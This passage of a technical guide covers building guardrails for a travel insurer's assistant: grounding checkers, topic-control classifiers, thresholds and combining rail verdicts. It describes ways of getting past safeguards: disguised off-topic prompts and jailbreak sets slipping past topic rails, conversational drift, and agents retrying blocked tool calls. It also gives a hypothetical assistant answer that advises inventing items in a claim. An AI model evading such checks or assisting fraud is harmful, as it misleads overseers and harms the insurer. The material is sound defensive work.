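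The quality of the check depends heavily on how well the LLM follows the prompt, and worked examples in the prompt help. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) added nine to the prompts of 12 general LLMs, and all but one of the models improved. The insurer could write its own examples, including a wrong payment limit that the model should reject and a fair paraphrase that it should accept.

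**Trained support scorers** are models built for this one task. AlignScore, from 2023, is an early example that NVIDIA's toolkit still supports. According to *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024), AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens and the answer into sentences. A small language model scores every sentence against every chunk. AlignScore then keeps each sentence's best score and averages these into one score for the answer.

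MiniCheck's main advance was its training data. GPT-4 wrote documents in which a reader had to combine two sentences to confirm a claim, then wrote new versions with one of the two missing. The model had to learn that the original document supports the claim and the new version usually doesn't. In 2024 the best MiniCheck model nearly matched GPT-4, with a balanced accuracy of 74.7% against 75.3%, and checking about 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4.

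Both models are now old, but training a small checker is still worthwhile. *SIRIN* (2026) compared detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of LLM outputs with human labels for unsupported content. It used AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random bad answer as more suspicious than a random good one, so random guessing scores 50%. On question answering, the small model Qwen3-4B scored 76.1% with only a prompt and 93.5% after training, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 88.8% with only a prompt. The gain on insurance policies could be smaller if they differ much from the training texts.

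A newer method checks an answer using a model's internal activations instead of its reply. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, ran answers through a second, open model and trained a small classifier on its internal states. This reached an AUROC of 88% to 89% on RAGTruth, at least 16.6 points better than asking the same model directly. Averaging the classifier's scores with those of a trained detector raised the AUROC to 92.4%. The method works even if the assistant's own model is closed, but the researchers needed 15,090 labelled answers to train the classifier.

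**A guard model with a groundedness category** can check both whether an answer is harmful and whether the documents support it. IBM's Granite Guardian takes the documents, the answer and the name of the criterion to test. In IBM's example, a document gives July 1964 as the date when Jonas Mekas first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat*, and also gives Mekas's date of birth. The answer uses the birth date as the screening date, and the guard model flags the claim. In its reasoning mode, it also identifies the wrong phrase, which helps in correcting the answer later.

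This convenience seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. In *Granite Guardian*, Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2025) reported an average AUROC of 85.4% for their first 8B model on a set of grounding tests, against 87.3% for the 7B version of MiniCheck. However, IBM trained and tested the model only on English, so an insurer with customers in several languages has to test it in the other languages itself.

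In NVIDIA's prompt, "yes" means that the evidence supports the answer, whereas in Granite Guardian's output it means that the answer has a problem. If a developer swaps one checker for the other without changing the code, the rail will block supported answers and pass unsupported ones.

### Combining the scores

Suppose the insurer's assistant answers the customer stranded by a strike with five claims. All the scores below are invented.

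| Claim in the draft | What the passages say | Support score |
|---|---|---|
| The policy treats a strike as a travel delay | The same | 0.97 |
| Cover starts after twelve hours | The same | 0.94 |
| The customer must keep the hotel receipt | The same | 0.91 |
| The policy pays up to €150 a night | €100 a night | 0.12 |
| The customer can claim online | The same | 0.88 |

The mean score is 3.82 / 5 = 0.76, so the answer passes a threshold of 0.5, and the customer books a hotel that costs €50 a night more than her policy covers. The minimum score is 0.12, which would fail the same threshold.

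AlignScore's overall score is an average over sentences, so supported sentences can offset unsupported ones. If supported sentences score about 0.9 and unsupported ones about 0.1, a five-sentence answer with two unsupported sentences still averages about 0.58. A developer who uses AlignScore to block answers should work with the separate sentence scores.

The minimum rule has its own price, because every extra claim is another chance of a false alarm. If the checker wrongly flags 2% of supported claims, and these errors are independent, the share of fully supported five-claim answers that it flags is:

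1 − (1 − 0.02)^5 = 9.6%

If all 99,000 of the insurer's acceptable answers contained five claims, the rail would wrongly block about 9,500 a day, or 9.6%. To stay at the running example's false-block rate of 3%, or 2,970 answers a day, the checker could wrongly flag only 0.6% of supported claims. The real rate would be somewhat lower than 9.6% if false alarms cluster in the same answers, for instance because one badly worded clause affects several claims.

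The insurer can block fewer fair answers without going back to the mean. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would still block the €150 claim, and it would let through a clumsy but fair paraphrase that scores 0.4. The insurer could also apply the minimum only to sentences about amounts, deadlines and conditions of cover, since customers are likely to act on these.

### How good current checkers are

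The LLM-AggreFact benchmark combines 11 datasets in which people labelled whether a document supports a claim. The table gives balanced accuracy on the whole benchmark and on its RAGTruth portion, the closest to the insurer's use. The first five rows come from Hobbs and Hinson (November 2026) and the rest from *HalluGuard* (2025).

| Checker | Type | Average of 11 datasets | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|
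| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% | 87.8% |
| nimble-v4-max | Decision model | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| Clef | Decision model | 79.0% | 87.3% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Decision model | 78.7% | 87.0% |
| nimble-v4 | Decision model | 77.8% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | General model | 77.6% | 85.9% |
| MiniCheck-7B | Trained support scorer | 77.4% | 84.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | Guard model | 76.5% | 82.2% |

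IBM released Granite Guardian 4.1 in April 2026. It averages 76.0%, or 76.4% with reasoning, according to its Ollama page, so the newer version is no better at this task.

The small gaps in this table are a poor basis for a purchase. The 95% confidence interval for GauntletScore alone runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, which covers the scores in the top four rows. The labels are also imperfect. Seo and colleagues examined 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including all 11 of these datasets, and found that 6.7% had the wrong label and 9.1% were ambiguous, so even a perfect checker would score well below 100% on the original labels. When the researchers corrected or removed those items, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth place among nine models.

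Balanced accuracy also hides the errors that matter most to a rail. On RAGTruth, one of GauntletScore's component models accepted 92.7% of supported claims and caught 78.9% of unsupported ones. The full system caught 90.8% of unsupported claims but accepted only 84.9% of supported ones. Under the minimum rule, again assuming independent errors, the single model would wrongly flag about 32% of fully supported five-claim answers, and the full system about 56%.

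Those rates are far too high for a rail that refuses to answer. The insurer's short answers about a known set of policies may be easier to check, but a developer still can't assume that a leading checker will reach the invented 3% target at its default setting. As with the content-safety rail, the developer has to set the threshold using labelled answers from the application itself.

Those labelled answers also show how common unsupported claims are. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 leaderboard from the company Vectara, on which the newest models from four leading developers added unsupported content to 6.5% to 19.2% of document summaries. The insurer's invented rate is 0.6%. If it were 6.5%, the same checker would be right in about 65% of the fact-checking rail's blocks instead of 14%.

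### Correcting, blocking or flagging

Scoring each claim separately lets the application repair an answer instead of discarding it. For the hotel question, it can send the draft back to the LLM with the failed sentence and the clause that sets the limit at €100, ask for a correction, and check the new draft. Deleting the failed sentence is quicker, but the application should not delete a condition or exclusion just because its wording scored badly. Without it, the answer could overstate what is allowed.

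The repair step can't fix errors that the checker misses. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the detector failed to flag 203 answers in which people had found unsupported content. The automatic judges that graded the repaired answers often disagreed, so it is hard to say how well the repairs worked. The insurer should have people read a sample of corrected answers.

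If the second draft also fails, the assistant can give the confirmed part of the answer and show the customer the clause for the rest, or it can pass the conversation to a person. A general warning that the answer may be inaccurate is a weaker choice because it does not tell the customer which of the five claims to doubt. If a third of good answers carry the warning, most people will also learn to ignore it.

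### The switch that turns the check on

The variable that turns on the fact check in NVIDIA's toolkit is called `$check_facts`, and a dialogue flow has to set it to `True` before the answer. For the insurer, such a flow could look like this:

```
define flow
  user ask about cover
  $check_facts = True
  bot answer about cover
```

The rail sets the variable back to `False` each time it runs, so each setting applies to only one answer. This flow also depends on the toolkit recognising the message as a question about cover. If the customer follows up with "and if I'm stuck for two nights?" and the toolkit doesn't match that message to this flow, the answer may go out unchecked.

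It is safer to set the variable in the flow that handles every answer based on retrieved documents. NVIDIA shows this pattern for applications with their own retrieval system. The insurer would run some unnecessary checks on small talk, but it wouldn't have to predict how customers phrase their questions.

Leaving out the prompt causes an error when the configuration loads, but leaving out the switch just skips the check. A third mistake is giving a reasoning model too few tokens. If it runs out before it gives a verdict, the toolkit records a score of 0 and blocks the answer. The default allowance is 1,024 tokens, so a developer who sees many unexplained refusals should check this limit first.

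### Checking without documents

Sometimes the knowledge base doesn't cover a question. For example, a customer might ask an insurer's assistant how long she can stay in Thailand without a visa, which isn't in any policy wording. The application can then ask the LLM the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. If they are 30, 60 and 90 days, the model is probably guessing.

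Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into a score. They sampled 20 extra answers and asked an LLM whether each one supported a given sentence of the original. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5:

inconsistency of a sentence = (x_1 + x_2 + ... + x_N) / N

On biographies written by GPT-3, the average score for a passage correlated at 0.78 with human ratings of its accuracy. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered the correlation only to 0.76. Comparing the biographies with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised it to 0.86, so consistency checking is a weaker substitute for checking against documents. NVIDIA's toolkit includes a version of consistency checking that samples two extra answers by default and has its own switch, `$check_hallucination`.

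Consistency checking fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 extra answers per question and separated errors the model always repeated from those that varied. A consistency-based detector had an AUROC of 82% to 92% on the varying errors, but only 36% to 54% on the repeated ones, which is no better than guessing. Larger models in the two families they studied made fewer varying errors, but about as many repeated ones or slightly more.

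A different model may not make the same mistake. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated Qwen2.5-14B's error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen kept giving the same wrong answer. These are older models answering trivia and science questions, so the overlap between today's models may differ. Still, the insurer has good reason to check answers with another developer's model. For visa rules, it would do better to add an official source to the knowledge base or have the assistant send customers to one.

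### Where support and truth part ways

If the insurer lowered its hotel limit from €150 to €100 in June and the old wording is still in the knowledge base, the rail will pass the old figure. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that evidence from the wrong date also caused errors in fact-checking with web search. The insurer should remove or label old wordings and search only the version that applies to the customer's policy, because someone who bought cover in May may still be entitled to €150.

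Retrieval can also miss the right passage. The rail will then reject a correct answer, because the retrieved text doesn't support it. If retrieval instead returns the clause for a more expensive policy, the rail will pass a wrong answer that matches it. Granite Guardian has a separate criterion for whether the retrieved text is relevant to the question. This may catch the first problem but probably not the second, because both clauses are about hotels.

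A checker told to use only the evidence should reject a true statement that isn't in the documents, such as that Lisbon is in Portugal. Often the missing fact is background knowledge. Seo and colleagues found a sports article that mentioned "United" and a claim about the "Red Devils", a nickname of Manchester United. A model that knew the nickname labelled the claim as supported, while a human annotator might not. About a fifth of the ambiguous items in their study depended on knowledge of this kind. The insurer's checker might similarly fail to match "strike", the word the customer and the assistant both use, with a clause about "industrial action", so the worked examples in its prompt should include such pairs.

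Arithmetic is another weak point. If the policy pays €100 a night, "you can claim €300 for three nights" is right, although no passage contains the number 300. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck did much worse than larger models on claims that need several steps of reasoning. *ThinknCheck* (2026) introduced a small checker that writes out its reasoning first, and a test made from school mathematics problems. Matching numbers is a poor remedy. A GauntletScore rule that compared the numbers in a claim with those in the source rejected 107 supported claims and caught 29 unsupported ones. The insurer can avoid most of the problem by having ordinary code calculate the amount and adding the result to the evidence.

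Omissions are the hardest errors to catch because the rail tests only the claims in the answer. Suppose the assistant correctly tells a customer that her policy pays €100 a night after twelve hours, but leaves out the exclusion for strikes announced before she booked. She may receive nothing even though every sentence in the answer is supported. The insurer could add a separate check that asks an LLM whether any retrieved passage contains a condition that would change the answer. This check can work only if the exclusions page is among those passages, so the application should always retrieve it for questions about cover.

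## Setting up the topic-control rail

An answer can be harmless and fully supported but still inappropriate for the application. For example, if the insurer's knowledge base includes a guide to Lisbon, the assistant could use it to recommend restaurants, and the content-safety and fact-checking rails would both pass the answer. To block such answers, the topic-control rail needs a written policy on which subjects the assistant may discuss.

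### Writing the topic policy

This rail allows only permitted topics, so the policy starts by defining the assistant's role. NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates*, a guide to the company's topic guard model, explains that questions outside the role count as off-topic by default. The developer then lists the forbidden subjects that customers might think belong to the role, such as cryptocurrency for a banking assistant.

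Borderline cases usually take the most work. A short policy for the insurer could look like this:

```
Role: answer customers' questions about our travel insurance.
Permitted: cover, exclusions, claims, prices, changing or
  cancelling a policy, greetings and small talk.
Forbidden: medical, legal or investment advice; other insurers'
  products; travel bookings; programming.
Borderline:
- Weather, strikes, unrest: only how they affect cover or a claim.
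- Medical emergency: give the assistance line's number, no treatment advice.
- Mixed questions: answer the insurance part and decline the rest.
Examples:
- "Does my policy cover a hurricane?" on-topic
- "Which Greek island has the best beaches?" off-topic
```

It helps to base the lists on messages people really send. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes an assistant for scientists who submit protein structures to a public archive. Its policy is to allow greetings and decline sales pitches, vendor registrations and job applications.

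Rules about tone belong outside the topic-control policy. NVIDIA's guard model returns "off-topic" if a message breaks any rule in the policy, including one about politeness, so a developer who mixes tone and topic rules can't tell from the output which kind the message broke.

A longer topic policy can work less well than a shorter one. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) measured how well LLMs followed topic policies in the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the assistant, without a separate rail. With one paragraph of policy, Llama 3.3 70B refused 18% of plainly off-topic questions. It refused 85% with six paragraphs, but only 71% with all eight. Mistral 24B refused nearly all off-topic questions under the full policy, but the share of permitted questions it accepted fell from 91% to 72%. A developer should therefore test each new version of the policy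 on both permitted and forbidden questions.

### Matching messages to example phrases

The oldest of the three main methods is the one in NVIDIA's original toolkit. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and a common measure of how close two lists a and b are is their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

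The toolkit finds the developer's example phrases that are closest to the user's message and shows them to an LLM, which writes a short label for what the user wants. If the label matches a dialogue flow, the flow determines what the assistant does next. The insurer could steer investment questions like this:

```
define user ask investment advice
  "Which shares should I buy?"
  "Is gold a good investment?"
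  "Where should I put my savings?"

define bot offer help with insurance
  "I can't advise on investments, but I can help with your travel policy."

define flow
  user ask investment advice
  bot offer help with insurance
```

Rebedea and colleagues found that each label needs at least three example phrases to work well. The method gives the developer exact control over the reply, which is useful for subjects that come up often. But when a message matches no flow, the LLM generates the next step itself, so a request for a wedding speech could get through if nobody wrote a flow for it.

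### A guard model that reads the rules

A guard model can apply the written policy to subjects that nobody listed. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemoguard-8b-topic-control* model card describes one that receives the policy and the conversation, then labels the latest user message on-topic or off-topic. The conversation helps the model classify messages such as "and what about there?", whose topic is unclear without context.

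NVIDIA trained its topic-control model on a version of CantTalkAboutThis, a dataset of 1,080 artificial conversations. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) had an LLM invent 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, then write a topic policy for each scenario and two conversations that followed it. The LLM then wrote "distractors", user messages that try to pull the assistant off its subject. For a harder test, two experts wrote about 100 distractors for 20 banking conversations.

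The table shows how often each model avoided the distractors, and how often it wrongly turned away a permitted message in the expert-written test.

| Model | LLM-written distractors avoided | Expert-written distractors avoided | Permitted messages turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-Instruct | 47% | 5% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, as the assistant | 74% | 53% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo, as a separate classifier | not tested | 58% | 3.1% |
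| 8B model trained on the dataset | not tested | 81% | 0.5% |
| 43B model, trained on GPT-4's version | 99% | 75% | 0.5% |
| 43B model, trained on Mixtral's version | 99.8% | 95% | 3.3% |

The experts' distractors were harder because they started from something already in the conversation. Once an assistant has confirmed a flight to Miami, a request for a book recommendation is easy to recognise as off-topic. A question about the best beaches near Miami is much harder to recognise, and the insurer's customers are likely to ask questions like this.

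These models are old, but the dataset is still used. NVIDIA recommends thorough testing outside the guard model's nine training domains. Sreedhar and colleagues list insurance as one of these domains, but the model card doesn't, so the insurer should test the guard model either way.

### A small classifier for relevance

In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024), Chua, Chan and Khoo of Singapore's Government Technology Agency trained small classifiers to judge whether a user's prompt is relevant to the system prompt. The same classifier can serve many applications because each application's system prompt defines its allowed topics.

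The team wanted a rail that would work before an application had any users, so they had no real off-topic prompts to learn from. They used GPT-4o to write more than two million pairs of system and user prompts, balanced between relevant and irrelevant pairs. They varied the domain, style and length, added random seed words to the instructions, and included edge cases such as very short or multilingual prompts.

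They trained two kinds of classifier on a small part of this data. A bi-encoder turns the system prompt and the user prompt into separate embeddings and then combines them, while a cross-encoder processes both prompts as a single text. Each outputs the probability that the user's prompt is off-topic. The table shows results on 17,201 artificial pairs kept out of training.

| Method | Off-topic prompts caught | Share of flags that are right |
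|---|---|---|
| Trained cross-encoder | 99% | 99% |
| Trained bi-encoder | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic prompts | 97% | 94% |
| Embedding match with six examples | 63% | 94% |
| Cosine similarity to the system prompt | 42% | 97% |

Embedding similarity is a weak topic check by itself. The trained classifiers seem to work very well, and each takes about 0.03 seconds per pair on an older graphics card.

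However, the insurer couldn't expect 99% of its flags to be right. If half the test prompts were off-topic, the cross-encoder flagged about 1% of the relevant ones. At the insurer, the same error rates would stop 198 off-topic answers a day and about 990 good ones. The test prompts also came from the same LLM as the training prompts. On prompts written by Llama 3.1 405B, the catch rate fell to 94% for the cross-encoder and 90% for the bi-encoder. Prompts from real people could lower these rates further, as the experts' distractors did for Sreedhar and colleagues' models.

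### Why a topic check also catches harm

Chua and colleagues then tried prompts that were harmful rather than just irrelevant, pairing each with a random system prompt. The bi-encoder flagged 99% of the prompts in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and 97% of those in another called TrustLLM. It flagged 86% of a set of localised harmful prompts. The cross-encoder flagged between 74% and 83% on the same three sets.

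The training data labelled prompts only for relevance, but the classifiers also caught harmful prompts because a request for a bomb recipe, for example, is irrelevant to a topic like healthcare policy.

They also flagged 82% and 68% of the attempts in JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The benchmark also includes harmless prompts, and flags on those counted as errors. But a harmless prompt paired with a random system prompt is usually off-topic too, so the false flags in this test are hard to interpret.

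Random pairing also makes the overlap look larger than it would be in practice. Someone who wants to misuse an insurer's assistant is more likely to ask about padding a claim than about building a bomb, and a topic check passes questions about claims. A real insurer would therefore have to measure what share of harmful answers its topic rail catches, because the 70% used here is invented.

### Checking the question or the answer

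All of these results are for user messages, and many topic checks don't run on the answer at all. NVIDIA's *Restrict Topics with Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B TopicControl NIM* states that topic control "only operates on user input". The template in NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* also runs the topic check only on the input. It runs a content-safety check and a general self-check on the output, but the self-check's rules don't cover permitted subjects.

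| Case | Check on the question | Check on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic question, off-topic answer | Can block before the LLM runs | Can block afterwards |
| Off-topic question, polite redirect | Blocks a reply that was fine | Should pass it |
| Permitted question, answer drifts | Passes | Can block |
| Off-topic question disguised as a permitted one | Often passes | Can block |

Checking the question takes less compute than checking the answer, because the application can skip retrieval and drafting if the message fails. But suppose a customer asks whether her policy covers skiing in Chamonix. The assistant says yes, then compares three resorts and recommends ski lessons for her children. An input check would miss the off-topic advice because her question was on topic.

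Another reason to check the answer is that a user can disguise an off-topic question, but the answer to a disguised physics question still has to contain the physics. Lei and colleagues rewrote exam questions to look like ordinary requests to a bank's or clinic's assistant. Llama 3.3 70B refused 70% of the plain questions and 4% of the disguised ones. GPT-5's refusal rate fell from 98% to 63%, while Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of both kinds. The study tested the assistants themselves, and newer models may do better, but the same disguise could fool a rail that reads only the question.

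To check answers, the insurer needs a guard model that accepts answers as input. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* describes one that takes a question, an answer and a custom policy, and whose training data includes CantTalkAboutThis. Its successor, described in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), also labels both the question and the answer. The policy should instruct the model to judge the answer and to treat a refusal of an off-topic request as on-topic, even if the refusal mentions the forbidden subject. Without that rule, the rail may block "I can't recommend shares" because it mentions shares.

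Scores on prompts are only a rough guide to how well this will work. NVIDIA's topic example for the older model checks only the user's message, and neither page reports a score for off-topic answers. Answers can be easier to judge than prompts because they spell out what a vague question left open, but they can also be harder because one off-topic paragraph may follow several good ones. A relevance classifier trained on user prompts would also need new training pairs made from answers. This seems feasible, since Singapore's agency has used the same method to detect some kinds of unwanted output.

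### Drift over many turns

A conversation can drift off topic gradually. A customer asks about the hotel limit, then which hotels near the airport cost less than that, then where to eat nearby. Each question is closely related to the one before, so the rail should compare every answer with the original policy and use the earlier messages only to work out what the customer means.

The assistant tends to become easier to distract as a conversation goes on. In a test by Sreedhar and colleagues, Mixtral-Instruct engaged with a distractor 26% of the time when it was the first user message and 52% of the time when it was the ninth. The rate rose only from 14% to 19% for GPT-4-turbo, and from 0% to 2% for the 43B model trained on the dataset. The test used just 20 conversations.

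Answering one off-topic question can also make an assistant more likely to answer others. Lei and colleagues' human-resources assistant, running on Llama 3.3 70B, refused 99.6% of plain off-topic questions at the start of a conversation, but only 53% immediately after it had answered a disguised one. When the insurer's rail blocks a draft, the application should therefore keep that draft out of the conversation history.

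Repeating the rules can help. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B broke a word limit in its second and third replies, then complied again after a reminder. Lei and colleagues followed each user message with a reminder to obey the system prompt. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate on disguised questions from 4% to 85%, and the model still accepted 98% of permitted questions. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of permitted questions fell from 97% to 57%, so developers have to test the reminder on their own model.

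*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes measuring how far a conversation's meaning has moved from a fixed starting point. The framework targets harm that builds up over several turns, but the same measure could show topic drift. An honest customer's conversation may move a long way, from buying a policy to claiming on it, so it is better to respond to a high drift score by running a more careful check than by blocking the answer.

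### Choosing the threshold

Suppose the insurer's topic rail scores each answer, and the insurer compares two thresholds. The lower threshold gives the error rates from the running example.

| Invented figures, per day | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 85% | 75% | −10 points |
| False-block rate | 2% | 0.2% | −1.8 points |
| Off-topic answers stopped | 170 | 150 | −20 |
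| Acceptable answers stopped | 1,980 | 198 | −1,782 |
| Share of these blocks that are right | 8% | 43% | +35 points |

The higher threshold lets through 20 more off-topic answers but blocks 1,782 fewer good ones, or about 89 for each extra miss. Most off-topic answers are a minor embarrassment, so the higher threshold is probably the better choice. Medical advice is more serious, but the insurer can add it to the content-safety rail's harm list instead of making the whole topic rail stricter.

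The higher threshold may also catch fewer harmful answers, but at most 20 more of them a day could reach customers while the content-safety rail is working.

Chua and colleagues report that thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 are typical for their classifier, but the insurer should set its own using labelled answers, as with the other two rails.

### Redirecting instead of blocking

A redirect reduces the harm of false blocks, because a customer whose insurance question was wrongly blocked can then rephrase it. Sreedhar and colleagues suggest replies that acknowledge the question and return to the task. For example, when a customer in the middle of a bank transfer asks how banks choose security questions, the assistant says briefly that the questions protect her and goes back to resetting her password.

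The sample policy in NVIDIA's tutorial specifies a polite redirect, but the topic model only returns a label, and the user gets a fixed refusal. The developer therefore has to build the redirect into the application. The insurer could replace the refusal with an offer of help, or send the draft back to the LLM with an instruction to keep only the part about insurance. For the Chamonix answer, the second option would leave the customer with the information she asked for.

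A plain block is better than a redirect when someone keeps trying to use the assistant as a free programming tool, since every redirect the LLM writes costs money and encourages another attempt. A block is also safer if the redirect might reveal part of the forbidden answer.

### Why broad assistants are hard to restrict

Topic control works best when the application has a narrow job. Chua and colleagues point out that "off-topic" means little if the system prompt allows the assistant to chat about anything. For example, an office assistant that helps staff with any kind of writing may have to discuss medicine or football. Its developer can only list forbidden subjects, so the rail won't block subjects that nobody foresaw.

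The insurer would have the same problem if its assistant covered travel in general. Beaches, restaurants and visas would all become permitted topics, so the rail would stop far fewer of the answers it blocks now. It might be better to keep separate assistants for claims and travel tips, each with its own policy, and send each question to the right one.

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse everything outside its purpose. Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) found in *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* that ordinary fine-tuning on examples worked best when the irrelevant requests in the training data were varied. Someone still has to decide which requests are irrelevant, and the insurer would have to retrain the model whenever that decision changed.

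## Combining the verdicts and delivering the answer in time

The three rails each return a verdict on a draft, and the application has to combine these into one decision while the customer waits for a reply.

### Why one objection is enough

Suppose a customer asks the insurer's assistant how to get more money for a lost suitcase. The assistant suggests adding a few invented items worth less than €50 each, because the claims guide requires no receipts below that amount. The content-safety rail flags the answer because fraud is on its harm list. The topic-control rail passes it because it is about claims, and the fact-checking rail passes it because the receipt rule is in the guide. Under a majority vote, the answer would pass two to one and reach the customer.

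A pass from the fact-checking rail means only that the documents support the answer's claims. It is not evidence that the answer is harmless, so it shouldn't override the content-safety rail's verdict. Specialised rails therefore need a veto rule that blocks an answer if any rail rejects it.

If the content-safety and topic-control rails miss harmful answers independently of each other, a veto rule stops 844 of the day's 1,000 violations in the insurer's invented figures (194 harmful answers, 480 unsupported and 170 off topic). A majority vote stops about 126, which are the harmful answers that both of those rails catch. It stops almost none of the other 800, because usually only one rail flags them.

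Averaging the scores has the same flaw. If an answer scores 0.95 for harm, 0.10 for lack of support and 0.05 for being off topic, the mean is 0.37, which is below a threshold of 0.5, so the answer passes.

### Several checkers for the same violation

Voting makes sense when all the checkers test for the same thing. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, used voting to label training data. They ran LLM answers through Google's Perspective API, OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, and took the majority verdict on whether each answer was harmful.

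Suppose the insurer buys three harm classifiers with independent errors, each of which catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 1% of acceptable ones. With c as the catch rate of one classifier, the combined catch rate is:

- any one blocks: 1 − (1 − c)^3
- two of three must agree: 3c^2(1 − c) + c^3
- all three must agree: c^3

The same formulas give the combined false-block rate if c is the false-block rate of one classifier.

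| Rule (invented figures) | Harmful answers caught | Acceptable answers wrongly blocked | Caught per day, of 200 | Wrongly blocked per day, of 99,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 90% | 1% | 180 | 990 |
| Any one of three blocks | 99.9% | 2.97% | 200 | 2,940 |
| Two of three must agree | 97.2% | 0.03% | 194 | 30 |
| All three must agree | 72.9% | 0.0001% | 146 | 0.1 |

The two-of-three rule catches more harmful answers than a single classifier and blocks fewer good ones. Letting any one classifier block an answer catches about five more harmful answers a day than the two-of-three rule, but it also blocks about 2,900 more good ones, or roughly 540 for each extra catch. Real classifiers tend to make some of the same mistakes, so the gains are usually smaller than in this table. The insurer would also pay for three checks on every answer.

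Voting also ignores how confident each checker is. A weighted rule takes this into account by combining the scores themselves:

s = w × s_1 + (1 − w) × s_2

If two harm checkers score an answer 0.95 and 0.40, the average is 0.675, and a threshold of 0.5 blocks it. A rule that needs both checkers to flag the answer would let it through. Averaging requires the scores to be on a similar scale, though. If a score of 0.7 means a likely violation from one checker and a routine answer from the other, their average means little.

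The exact weights may matter less than the threshold. Rathmayr and colleagues weighted their classifier at 0.55 and a trained grounding detector at 0.45. Switching to equal weights lowered the AUROC by only 0.04 percentage points, but F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5 fell from 82.0% to 80.4%. A developer who changes the weights should therefore retune the threshold.

### How vetoes add up

Under a veto rule, an acceptable answer reaches the customer only if every rail passes it. If the insurer's three rails err independently, the share of acceptable answers that they wrongly block between them is:

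1 − (1 − 0.005) × (1 − 0.03) × (1 − 0.02) = 5.4%

The rails wrongly block about 5,360 good answers a day and correctly block 844, so only about one block in seven is right. There would be fewer wrong blocks if the rails often blocked the same good answers.

With rates this small, the combined rate is close to the sum of the separate ones (5.5%), so a developer can set a limit on total false blocks and divide it among the rails. The fact-checking rail accounts for more than half of the insurer's total. A fourth rail with a false-block rate of 1%, perhaps for personal data, would add about 940 wrong blocks a day. Raising the topic-control rail's threshold, which cut its false-block rate from 2% to 0.2% in the earlier example, would reduce the daily total from 5,360 to about 3,640.

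### Different actions for different rails

A wrong block also does less damage if the customer still gets an answer. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing guardrails for detecting a problem without determining what to do next, and points out that refusing to act isn't always safe. It gives the example of an AI system that refuses to steer a car away from an obstacle. The insurer's stranded customer is in less danger, but a refusal could still leave her without a hotel.

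The action can depend on how serious the violation is. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about academic policy. It automatically corrects minor violations in a draft and rejects a draft with major ones. If the assistant turns down a question as out of scope, it searches its documents for related material and offers rephrased questions that the user can click. The insurer could do the same when the topic-control rail wrongly classifies a customer's question about "the best insurance for skiing" as a request to compare companies.

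Once the rails have different actions, the application also needs an order of precedence, because two rails may flag the same draft. The simplest order puts the strictest action first. If the content-safety rail triggers a refusal and the fact-checking rail triggers a correction, the customer gets the refusal. Otherwise, the LLM might correct the figures in advice on committing fraud, and the customer would receive it.

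### A second opinion on borderline scores

Wrongly blocked answers often have scores near the threshold, so the application can send only the blocked answers in that range to a slower, more accurate checker. Suppose 2,000 of the fact-checking rail's 2,970 wrong blocks and 100 of its 480 correct ones have support scores between 0.3 and 0.5. The second checker reviews these 2,100 answers and clears 70% of the good ones and 10% of the unsupported ones.

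In this invented case, 1,400 more good answers reach customers each day, along with ten more unsupported ones. Combined with the higher topic threshold, this would cut the stack's wrong blocks from 5,360 a day to about 2,250. Answers that score below 0.3 stay blocked without a second check, which keeps the cost down and prevents the second checker from releasing the clearest violations.

### Redrafting with the objection attached

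If the application requests a new draft without explaining why the first one failed, the LLM may well repeat the mistake. *RAIL Guard* (2026) presents a system that sends the rewriting model the failed checks and the reasons for each failure. This model can be the original one, another model or a dedicated safety-trained one.

Some evidence from agents suggests that giving a reason helps. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested a guardrail that blocks an agent's tool calls with or without an explanation. With explanations, blocked calls across all the models fell from 983 to 719. The smallest Qwen model tried each forbidden action 1.4 times, down from about 1.9. Agents corrected 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Overall task success rose from 68.9% to 70.9%, but this could be due to chance.

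A wrong hotel limit should be easier to fix than a forbidden tool call, because the application can supply the clause with the right figure. The application should keep both the failed draft and the objection to it out of the conversation history.

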